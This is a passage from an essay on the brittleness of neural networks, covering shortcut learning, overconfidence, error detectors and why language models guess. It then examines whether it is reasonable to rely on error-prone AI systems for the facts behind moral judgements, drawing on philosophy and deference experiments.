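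The networks lost half their predictive performance on scans from other hospitals. To test whether the side markers mattered, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a scan with COVID-19 and a scan without it. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the first scan and rose by a factor of about a million for the second. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

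Testing at a new hospital is a good way to catch shortcuts, but it can miss some. DeGrave and colleagues found differences in patient positioning in both of their collections, so a network could use them and still pass. Choosing scans from a single region didn't solve the problem either. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that COVID-19 networks were accurate on scans from familiar sources but performed poorly on scans from new ones.

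Shortcuts fit more of the six cases than non-robust features do. Classifiers relied on snow to recognise shovels, and KataGo probably relied on a way of judging groups that fails for large rings. A short distance usually makes walking sensible, and the models followed that pattern in the car wash question even when they could state the relevant fact if asked. The Gaza error also fits if Grok matched the new picture to an old caption about a similar one, but xAI has not confirmed this.

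Driverless car failures are doubtful examples of shortcut learning. Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, which resembles a shortcut, but the National Transportation Safety Board attributed this to the system's design, not to something a network had learned. There is too little public evidence to tell whether a shortcut caused Waymo's failures with closed lanes. Failures on altered images are poor examples because the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found, called non-robust features, keep working on new, ordinary photographs until somebody tampers with the images. Testing on new data can therefore expose shortcuts, but finding non-robust features takes an attack.

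### Confidence that grows with distance

Neither of these causes explains why a network is so confident about an input that resembles nothing it has seen. Suppose a network has two labels, and their scores for an input of size x are 2x and x. The scores differ by x, so the softmax formula gives 73% confidence in the first label at x = 1 and 99.995% at x = 10. The network is far more confident about inputs of size 10 even if all its training examples had sizes near 1.

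Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that something similar happens in a large class of deep networks. A ReLU is a common unit that passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A network of these units divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and its scores are linear within each region. If an input keeps growing in a fixed direction, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the top two scores grows steadily and the confidence approaches 100%, unless two labels have identical weights in that region, which hardly ever happens in practice.

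A common way to correct overconfidence is to divide all the scores by a constant, but the network still becomes overconfident on more extreme inputs. If the constant is 5, the two-label network reaches 99.995% confidence at x = 50 instead of x = 10. Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't help either, because confidence on these inputs is high.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment. They multiplied random noise by a growing factor until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident in some label, which typically took a factor of 8.1. They then cut the pixel values back to the permitted range. The network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images.

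Training can reduce this confidence for some inputs. The researchers trained another network to give equal confidence to every label when it saw noise, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence. The table shows each network's average confidence in its top label, which can't be lower than 10% when there are ten labels.

| Pictures | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
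| Familiar kinds (CIFAR-10) | 94.9% | not given here |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Small photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.4% |

The figure missing from the table's first row is 94.8%, so training with noise barely changed the network's confidence on familiar pictures. The training did not reduce its accuracy either. But the network was as confident as before about photographs of unfamiliar objects, which are the unfamiliar inputs a camera is most likely to supply.

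This cause fits the evolved patterns that AlexNet labelled with high confidence and the pike that the toy network called a dog. It fits the six main cases less well. Altered images lie very close to ordinary ones, and Inception-v3 was rarely confident in its wrong answers about odd poses. A Go board limits how extreme a position can be. The theorem doesn't cover today's language models, because their calculations aren't made up of linear pieces.

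### Real patterns that people miss

If networks use patterns that people can't see, some of their apparent errors might reflect knowledge that people lack. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects this possibility to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before some future time and blue after it. Every emerald found so far is both green and grue, so past observations alone can't explain why people expect the next one to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that had helped their ancestors survive. Buckner points out that networks measure similarity differently, in a way that might work better for problems those ancestors never faced, such as predicting how proteins fold.

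Buckner doesn't conclude that people should trust every such pattern, since some may be artefacts, which help with prediction but come from the method of observation. For example, a lens flare in a photograph indicates where the light source is, but nobody at the scene would have seen the flare. Other patterns may be real but invisible to people, like the colours that some birds can see in each other's plumage. He suggests finding out how particular network designs produce artefacts, checking whether very different methods find the same pattern, and testing whether changing the pattern changes the thing it is supposed to indicate.

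Altered images support Buckner's argument best, since Ilyas and colleagues showed that the hidden patterns in them do predict labels. Some evidence also suggests that people are somewhat sensitive to these patterns. Buckner cites one study in which altered images misled people who saw them only briefly, and another in which people guessed a network's labels for meaningless images better than chance.

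But a model can detect a real pattern and still give the wrong answer. If an attacker adds a gibbon pattern to a photograph of a panda, "gibbon" is false for someone who wants to know what was in front of the camera. Buckner anticipates this objection and replies that artificially made images usually have no true answer about what they depict. That is fair for evolved patterns, which never showed anything, but the altered image began as a photograph of a real panda.

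The X-ray networks fail Buckner's causal test too, because moving a side marker changes the network's answer without changing anything in the patient's lungs. They also show that checking one method against another can miss a shortcut both share. When DeGrave and colleagues trained simpler networks on the same scans, performance fell just as much at new hospitals. Testing on scans from another source exposed the shortcut, which agreement between networks would not have done.

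Buckner's argument rarely excuses the errors in the other cases. KataGo lost under the rules of Go. The woman in Tempe was crossing the road, and the girl in the photograph was Mariam Dawwas. Models that recommended walking to the car wash often changed their answer when someone asked how the car would get washed. The argument is still a good reason not to dismiss a network's unexplained success at predicting something.

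### Thresholds and detectors

A system that can't avoid an error might still signal that one is likely. The simplest method is a confidence threshold. The system answers if its confidence is high enough and otherwise leaves the case to a person or another system. In an invented example, a network labels 800 of 1,000 pictures correctly, and 600 of its right answers and 30 of its wrong ones pass the threshold. The error rate among accepted answers falls from 20% to 4.8%, but a person has to check the other 370 pictures, including 200 that the network had labelled correctly.

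How well this works depends on how reliably confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Shin and Kim measured that reliability in 2026 on 77 sets of damaged or unusual ImageNet pictures. Each score below is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer had the higher confidence, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
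| The network's own confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Confidence plus Shin and Kim's detector | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |
| Distance from nearby training pictures | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Distance from the average of each class | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |

Plain confidence is therefore a useful warning on unusual pictures, though it ranks about one pair in six in the wrong order. The methods in the last two rows come from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs, and on one network they did no better than chance. An unfamiliar input isn't always misclassified. A network may label a blurred dog correctly but confuse two breeds in an ordinary photograph.

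Shin and Kim's detector uses the numbers the network calculates just before its final scores. It removes the main directions of variation, which the confidence already reflects, and compares what remains with training pictures of the predicted class. If the picture is unusual for that class, the detector lowers its rating. It improved on plain confidence by less than 0.01 on all three networks. It can't detect an error when the picture looks typical of the wrong class, and Shin and Kim did not test it on deliberate attacks.

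Attacks can make a network's confidence misleading. When Hein and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 pictures by up to a tenth of the brightness range, an ordinary network was almost 100% confident in its labels. When an altered picture was paired with an unaltered one, the network was more confident about the altered picture in about 97% of pairs. A confidence threshold would have accepted the altered pictures and rejected some of the unaltered ones.

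Other detectors look for signs of tampering. One method compares a network's answer for a picture with its answers for smoothed or simplified copies. A large disagreement suggests an attack. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, note that attackers can design images to avoid this check. Their own method tracks how the network processes a picture layer by layer and scores how closely this matches what is typical for the predicted class. They use this score to look for ordinary errors, unfamiliar inputs and attacks, and report better results than earlier methods on two networks.

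Not every method of this kind is dependable. Arunan J (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, trained a second network to predict a classifier's errors from its internal calculations. Three training runs scored 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962 on the scale Shin and Kim used, so one detector was useless. Plain confidence scored only 0.505 in this test, far below Shin and Kim's results. The pictures and networks were different, but such a large gap is a reason to be cautious about the comparison.

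### Why language models guess

A language model can say that it doesn't know, but developers have had little incentive to teach it to. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare the models to students taking an exam. If a right answer earns one point and a blank or wrong answer earns nothing, a student who doesn't know should guess. Likewise, a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. It adds that people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, which also encourages models to guess.

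Kalai and colleagues trace these guesses to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. The model can learn spelling from patterns in that text, but no pattern predicts a person's birthday. Their analysis implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model at this stage should invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives. They asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

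OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the effect of scoring by comparing two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini wins, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI proposes penalising confident errors more than uncertainty and giving partial credit for appropriate doubt. If a wrong answer costs k points, a model that has a probability p of being right should answer only when:

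p − k × (1 − p) > 0, which means p > k ÷ (1 + k)

If there is no penalty for wrong answers, any guess is worthwhile. With a penalty of 1 point, answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence, and with a penalty of 9, only above 90%. On the SimpleQA results, a penalty of 0.05 points would put GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead of o4-mini. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4 points per hundred questions and o4-mini would score −51. A model that never answered would score zero and beat both, because even GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on only 46% of the questions it attempted.

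The comparison shows that a model can abstain much more often with little loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show that scoring caused the difference, since the two models differ in other ways. A stronger test would train copies of one model under different scoring rules. GPT-5-thinking-mini's results show that a developer can train a model to abstain even while the usual benchmarks reward guessing. The ability to reason at length doesn't by itself make a model abstain. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that two earlier reasoning models declined more questions than models without extended reasoning. But o4-mini, a later reasoning model, declined almost none.

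Guessing was still common in 2026. The models in Epstein's test of Australian medical rules could decline to answer but rarely did.

Better scoring would help most when a model's probabilities are spread over several answers, as when it gives a different birthday at every attempt. It would help less with the car wash question, which most of the models in Wunderlich's test got wrong on every repeat. A model that assigns a wrong answer a probability close to 1 will still give that answer under a heavy penalty for errors, because its probabilities still give answering a higher expected score than declining to answer.

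## Relying on brittle systems for the facts behind moral judgements

Someone who gets a false answer from an AI system may act on it, and some of those actions matter morally. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) starts with a small example. Someone has finished a drink and wants to recycle the cup because she cares about the environment. Her values alone don't tell her which bin to use. She also needs to know what the cup is made of and whether anyone recycles the contents of the nearest bin. If she is wrong about either, she may do something that is wrong by her own values.

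These are non-moral facts, meaning facts about what exists, what happened or what an action will cause. Larger decisions depend on them too. A government deciding whether to quarantine a town needs to know how fast a disease spreads and how many people it kills. People often misjudge such risks because fear makes an outcome seem more probable. Giubilini and Savulescu point out that plague outbreaks in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria did not, although those diseases cause more illness and death.

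### An observer who knows every fact

The philosopher Roderick Firth made complete factual knowledge part of a theory about what moral statements mean. On his 1952 account, a moral statement about an act means that an "ideal observer" would react to the act in a certain way, for instance with approval. The observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture and use all of them at once. It is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and in other respects normal. Firth gave it all the facts, rather than only the morally relevant ones, because deciding which facts are relevant would already assume part of what the theory was supposed to explain.

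Critics objected that no human being fits this description. Giubilini and Savulescu propose an artificial moral advisor, software that would come closer. The user tells the software what she values, or it infers her principles from her answers to questions about particular situations. It then gathers information, estimates the likely results of each option, and ranks the options by how well they meet her standards. When they wrote, a phone app already did a simple version of this by finding restaurants that served vegan food or meat from humanely raised animals.

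Firth's observer would give everybody the same verdict, but the advisor bases its recommendation on the user's values and on facts that mostly come from the software. An error in those facts carries over into the recommendation, so even an impartial, dispassionate and perfectly consistent advisor could give advice that sends the cup to landfill.

### Taking someone's word for it

Many philosophers are uneasy about accepting a moral conclusion on somebody else's word but see nothing wrong with accepting a factual one that way. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) illustrates the difference with two stories. Adam's father is in a coma. Further treatment would probably give him ten more years of life, though of reduced quality, but if he dies, his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it recommends and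 sleeps well. Charles's car makes a funny noise, so he takes it to a garage that a knowledgeable friend has always found reliable and follows the engineer's advice without further thought.

Adam seems shallow and Charles seems sensible. Sparrow adds that much of the advice people want on moral questions is about facts. For example, Adam might ask the doctors what his father's life would be like if he survived. Sparrow treats such facts as no different from those in a practical problem.

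Some people doubt that moral deference is so bad. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, notes that young children must defer to become moral agents at all, and that a sociopath often should defer. Even an ordinary adult should perhaps defer when learning a moral fact any other way would be too burdensome. But this disagreement is about deference on moral questions, so both sides can agree that Charles did nothing wrong.

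Charles's trust is reasonable because his friend's experience of the garage probably applies to his car. Suppose, though, that the garage is excellent with most cars but confidently misdiagnoses one rare engine, which the friend has never had. Her recommendation is honest and well founded, but it won't help Charles if his car has that engine.

A distinction in Landes, Voinea and Uszkai's *Rage Against the Authority Machines* suggests that a chatbot's unreliability may undermine its factual advice more than its moral advice. A person can tell someone that it is raining or point at the window. Any reason to doubt the speaker is a reason to doubt what they say, but someone who looks out of the window can see the rain for themselves. A moral argument can work like pointing. If a chatbot suggests that selling a promised laptop to a higher bidder would betray a relative's trust, the user can judge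 that for herself, however unreliable the chatbot is. But if it tells her where a photograph was taken, she usually has to believe it or look for another source.

The boundary between facts and values isn't perfectly sharp either. Sparrow observes that a system that diagnoses disease has to balance missed cases against false alarms, which is an ethical choice. If a scan has a 4% chance of showing cancer, a report of "no cancer" would be right 96 times in 100. Whether that report is acceptable depends on how bad it is to miss a cancer.

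### The argument from brittleness

Few philosophers seem to have argued directly from brittleness to a conclusion about moral judgement. Hvorecký (2023), in *Ethics and Epistemology of AI Intertwined*, comes close. He argues that adversarial attacks, together with the difficulty of understanding what neural networks know, are grounds for doubting that they can work well where "robust human categories are central", and he counts ethics among those areas. His target is AI systems operating in ethics, whereas the argument here is about systems that only supply facts. It can be set out like this:

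1. A sound moral judgement about a case needs true beliefs about the relevant non-moral facts.
2. Relying on a source for those facts is reasonable only if its errors are rare, or the user can detect them, in the cases where she uses it.
3. Brittle systems make errors on unusual inputs, often without warning.
4. Morally hard cases are often unusual, or their facts are contested.
5. So relying on brittle systems for the facts in morally hard cases is often unreasonable.

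The opening premise applies only to false beliefs that would change the judgement if corrected. If every bin on the street goes to the same recycling plant, it doesn't matter if the woman with the cup mixes up two of them. People who act on good evidence aren't to blame if it turns out to be false, but that doesn't make their judgement correct. Those who accused the French politician of spreading disinformation may have believed Grok, but he was still innocent.

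The claim about unusual inputs holds more strongly for some systems than for others. KataGo and the chatbots in the news tests gave little warning of their errors, but the confidence of image classifiers was a fairly useful guide to their accuracy, even on unusual photographs. Researchers have run few of these tests on the strongest models of late 2026, so the claim is less well supported for those models.

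The premise about morally hard cases is the least secure. Graff (2024) offers some support for it in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*. He argues that no finite set of rules can cover all the morally relevant features, because many are unique to a situation or relationship. For example, whether a healthcare robot should alert a patient's family depends on how well the patient can make decisions and whether the family is overbearing, and families can be overbearing in any number of ways. He adds that a system that learns from examples may generalise from them wrongly.

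But a case can be morally hard without being factually unusual. Adam's choice is agonising, yet intensive care doctors regularly have to estimate what a coma patient's life will be like.

Contested facts are a better reason to accept the premise. In the European broadcasters' tests, chatbots did much worse when the facts were unsettled. When blame depends on a fact, some people also have a motive to lie about it, and false text in a model's input can change its answer. But nobody seems to have measured how often morally hard cases involve unusual inputs, so any figure is an assumption.

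### A source that is right 98% of the time

The effect of that assumption is easy to calculate. Suppose that a source is right about 99% of ordinary cases and 60% of unusual ones. Unusual cases make up 2% of all the cases people ask about but 30% of the morally hard ones. The error rate is:

error rate = share of ordinary cases × 1% + share of unusual cases × 40%

| | Unusual cases | Errors from ordinary cases | Errors from unusual cases | Total error rate |
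|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 2% | 0.98% | 0.80% | 1.8% |
| Morally hard cases | 30% | 0.70% | 12.00% | 12.7% |

The source is the same in both rows. In a test on a representative sample, it would be right about 98% of the time, but someone who consulted it only on morally hard questions would get a wrong answer about one time in eight.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that 30% of morally hard cases are unusual. If only 5% were, the error rate would be just under 3%, which most people would probably accept. The result also depends on how many facts a judgement needs. If it needs five, and errors are independent within each kind of case (usual or unusual), the chance that at least one fact is wrong is 6.6% for all cases and 31% for morally hard ones, though not every wrong fact would change the verdict.

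### Three models that agree

A careful user might put the question to three models and trust the answer if they agree. This works well if the models make their mistakes independently. If each model has a 40% chance of being wrong on a yes-or-no question about an unusual case, all three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) and all three are wrong 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). They therefore agree 28% of the time, and a unanimous answer is wrong in 6.4 ÷ 28, or 23%, of cases, compared with 40% for a single model.

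Now suppose that in 30% of unusual cases something misleads all three models at once, such as an outdated rule that they all learned. In the remaining 70%, each is wrong independently one time in seven. Each model still has a 40% error rate, but all three are now wrong together 30.2% of the time and right together 44.1% of the time. A unanimous answer is therefore wrong 41% of the time, so it is no more reliable than an answer from one model.

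There is good evidence that models share errors. The same altered image can mislead many of them, and nearly all the models in the Australian test gave the same outdated vaccine recommendation. Models learn from overlapping data, often by similar methods. A source that works differently is a better check than another model. For a news photograph, that could be a reverse image search or the agency that published it.

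### Strange errors and who is to blame

The premise about reliance implies that the number of errors is what matters. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) argue in *Learning to Live with Strange Error* that this number isn't enough. They imagine an oncologist who is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and a medical AI that is right in 990. The two disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. Rathkopf and Heinrichs deny that the AI's higher accuracy is enough to make its answer better justified, although this seems obvious.

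In a thought experiment from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, Roger is almost always right about whether a photograph shows a cube, but he occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. A mistake like that would make most people doubt that Roger knew what he was doing even when he was right. People usually learn enough from a human expert's error count because they already know roughly what human errors are like, but they have no such background knowledge about a neural network.

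This isn't fully convincing for a single yes-or-no question. If both records come from patients like this one and nothing else is known, the AI is more likely to be right, however odd its ten mistakes were. But the kind of error still matters for two reasons. First, some errors do more harm than others. If each of the oncologist's 50 errors does one unit of harm and each of the AI's ten does 20, the AI does four times as much harm in total. Second, a bizarre mistake suggests that the system relies on the wrong features, as the X-ray networks did when they identified the hospital. In that case, its record may not hold for the next patient.

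Rathkopf and Heinrichs call an error strange if it results from a change in the input that people can't notice or would consider irrelevant, and if people who knew the truth would find the answer radically wrong. The panda labelled as a gibbon is their best-known example. They also include accidental errors, such as those on the naturally difficult photographs in ImageNet-A. A system that chooses among hundreds of diagnoses can be radically wrong in many more ways than one that only reports whether a disease is present.

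Grok's answer about the girl in Gaza probably doesn't count as a brittle failure, because a person could also mistake one starving child for another. It did harm partly because it was believable. Anyone can see that a panda labelled "gibbon" is a mistake, but someone who doesn't know a photograph's origin sees no sign that the date and place given for it are false. The most dangerous errors about distant events may therefore be the believable ones.

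Strange errors also complicate blame. On most philosophical accounts, people are culpable for a harm only if they knew it was likely, or failed to do something that would have revealed this. No amount of diligence would have revealed a particular strange error in advance, so Rathkopf and Heinrichs conclude that engineers are usually not to blame for it. They still hold developers who test carelessly culpable for ordinary errors, which show up in testing. They also say that anyone who knows strange errors happen must allow for them, and that hospitals may have to warn patients about them. Because it will often be unclear who is at fault, they recommend ways of compensating victims that don't depend on assigning blame.

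The same reasoning applies to users. Sparrow says that if the mechanic's advice turns out to be wrong, Charles can take comfort in having made the right choice on the information he had. Someone who knows that chatbots misidentify new photographs can take less comfort, especially if she uses a chatbot's answer to accuse a named person of lying.

### How far people defer

Brittle systems would be less dangerous if people were cautious with them. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) ran three experiments with people in Britain to test whether they are. Participants considered everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after someone online offers $300, and answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

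In the first experiment, 189 people read advice that GPT-4o had written. The researchers told some of them that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers roughly 13 points more selfish than people who read altruistic advice. The supposed author had no detectable effect on their answers, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

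In the second, 490 people first answered some dilemmas and then tried out an "AdviceAI". It gave half of them useful advice, while the researchers had instructed it to give the others useless advice. When one person asked how to deal with lazy teammates, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the quality of the useful version at 38 and the useless one at −33. Everyone then saw competent advice about a dilemma they had already answered and could change their answer.

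People who had seen the system fail said they trusted it less, but its advice was no less persuasive. Selfish and altruistic advice moved people's answers about 24 points apart when it came from the good advisor and 29 points apart when it came from the bad one, a difference that could be due to chance.

The third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for the advice. All the advice was selfish, but some people read sensible reasons, some read only a recommendation and a summary of the dilemma, and some read absurd reasons, including a warning that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated. The bare recommendation moved answers about 7 points towards selfishness, and adding sensible reasons did not move them detectably further. The absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good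 enough and, if it does, defer to it.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports a similar result for a moral dilemma. ChatGPT's advice influenced people with or without an argument, and also when the researchers attributed it to a moral advisor. According to the study, this influence comes from the dilemma itself, not from the chatbot's skill at arguing.

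These experiments concern moral advice, and each dilemma came with all its facts, so they don't show how readily people accept a chatbot's factual claims. Nothing real was at stake either, and the third experiment had no group that answered twice without advice, so some of the change between answers may have had other causes. Still, the results are discouraging for anyone hoping that users will detect errors. Users who quickly check for nonsense will catch the dancing and the sentient laptops, but not a fluent answer that gives the wrong year.

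### Wrong facts and unstable verdicts

An AI system can also get the facts right and judge them badly. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang and colleagues (2021) introduced Delphi, a neural network trained on people's moral judgements of short descriptions, such as that "helping a friend" is generally good but "helping a friend spread fake news" is not. They reported that it handled new situations well but called it imperfect. After some of its disturbing answers spread on Twitter, its developers released versions with stronger guards against hate speech and prejudice, according to Brown Political Review's *Artificial Ethics*.

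In the fake news example, Delphi judges a description, so somebody has to establish first that the news is fake. If the news is true, Delphi will condemn an innocent friend even when its verdict fits the description. Better moral training wouldn't prevent this, because the error is in the description. Delphi can also misjudge an accurate description, which is a separate problem that a better source of facts wouldn't prevent.

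Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, measured how stable such verdicts are. They gave language models thousands of versions of a dilemma in which a driverless car's brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups of people. They then changed morally irrelevant details. The table shows how often four models switched to the other group or otherwise changed their answer.

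| Change | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options labelled "(A)" and "(B)", not "Case 1" and "Case 2" | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| Options in the opposite order | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| Instruction to answer in one word phrased as a question | 69% | 9% | 30% | 11% |
| Asked which case is better "for you", not "for autonomous driving" | 14% | 11% | 36% | 14% |

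Mistral 7B's 78% suggests that it chose mainly by position. The largest of the four models was generally steadier, but it still changed about a fifth of its answers when only the labels were different. The models were set to vary their answers somewhat at random, so some answers would probably have changed even if the researchers had repeated the question word for word. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be more stable. On scenarios without a conflict between values, models did well regardless of wording.

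Oh and Demberg also found that instability can look like a moral principle. In an earlier study's scenarios, the option that favoured the larger group appeared about three times as often under "Case 1" as under "Case 2". A model that always picked "Case 1" would therefore have appeared to favour saving more lives.

Unstable verdicts are a strong objection to using these models as moral judges. A hard dilemma may have no single right answer, but the verdict shouldn't depend on whether an option is called "Case 2" or "(B)". The objection is weaker against the artificial moral advisor, which takes its values from the user. Factual answers can also change with the wording, but a user can check them against records, measurements or witnesses.

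### Replies to the argument

One reply is that people make ridiculous mistakes too. More than a quarter of those polled would have walked to the car wash. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that AI combines abilities and weaknesses in patterns unlike those of people, and that one bizarre failure doesn't show that a system lacks intelligence. Falling for optical illusions doesn't show that people lack intelligence either.

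This is a good answer to critics who infer from a mislabelled panda that a network understands nothing. But the argument from brittleness depends only on the system making errors in cases where someone relies on its answer, not on how intelligent it is. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves expect even the most capable systems to fail sometimes at tasks that look obvious.

A stronger form of the reply compares error rates. Suppose the alternative to the source in the worked example is a person who is wrong about 5% of ordinary cases and 10% of unusual ones. The source is wrong less often than the person over all cases (1.8% against 5.1%), but more often in morally hard cases (12.7% against 6.5%). The source is better as long as fewer than about 12% of the cases are unusual. Waymo's record is a real example of this pattern, since its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers but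 repeatedly drove into closed lanes.

But if the person is wrong about 30% of unusual cases, the person and the AI system have about the same error rate on morally hard ones, at 12.5% and 12.7%. People following a distant war through social media may well do that badly. So a good average can justify using AI for most questions, but justifying it for morally hard ones would require testing people and AI systems on the same cases.

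Users can also check a source's answers, often with a web search, but how much this helps depends on whether they know what to check. In 1,000 morally hard cases, the source in the example makes 127 errors, 120 of them in the 300 unusual cases. A user who can recognise those 300 and checks them thoroughly is left with seven errors, while one who can't recognise them and checks 300 cases at random is left with about 89. Checking everything would work, but people wanted an artificial advisor because they lacked the time to gather the facts themselves. Some facts also can't be checked in time. Adam, for example, can't find out what his father's life would be like until he has made his decision.

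The most practical reply is to use AI only where someone has tested it. Graff suggests that artificial moral agents may still be feasible in restricted areas of public morality, where sensitivity to unique features matters less. Similarly, an app that covers only one city's bins, and has been tested on them, could be a good source of facts for the woman with the cup. The argument from brittleness doesn't apply to such an app, because its errors are rare in the cases where people use it.

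That reply leaves the problem of knowing where the tested area ends. The X-ray networks did worse on scans from another hospital, although reading a chest X-ray looks like the same task everywhere. Tested areas can also change, as the Australian vaccine rules did. A general chatbot will respond to almost any question, so users have to notice for themselves when a question falls outside the tested area.

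Humphreys has proposed a stricter rule, under which a model may be used only if none of its answers is further from the truth than some agreed limit. Rathkopf and Heinrichs, who discuss the rule for medicine, see two difficulties. Tests cover a finite number of inputs, so nobody can be certain that a model never exceeds the limit. The rule would also reject some accurate models that occasionally give bizarre answers, in favour of others that make more mistakes but only familiar ones. A hospital might reasonably accept that trade-off for a system that works unsupervised, and refuse it for one whose results a radiologist always reads.
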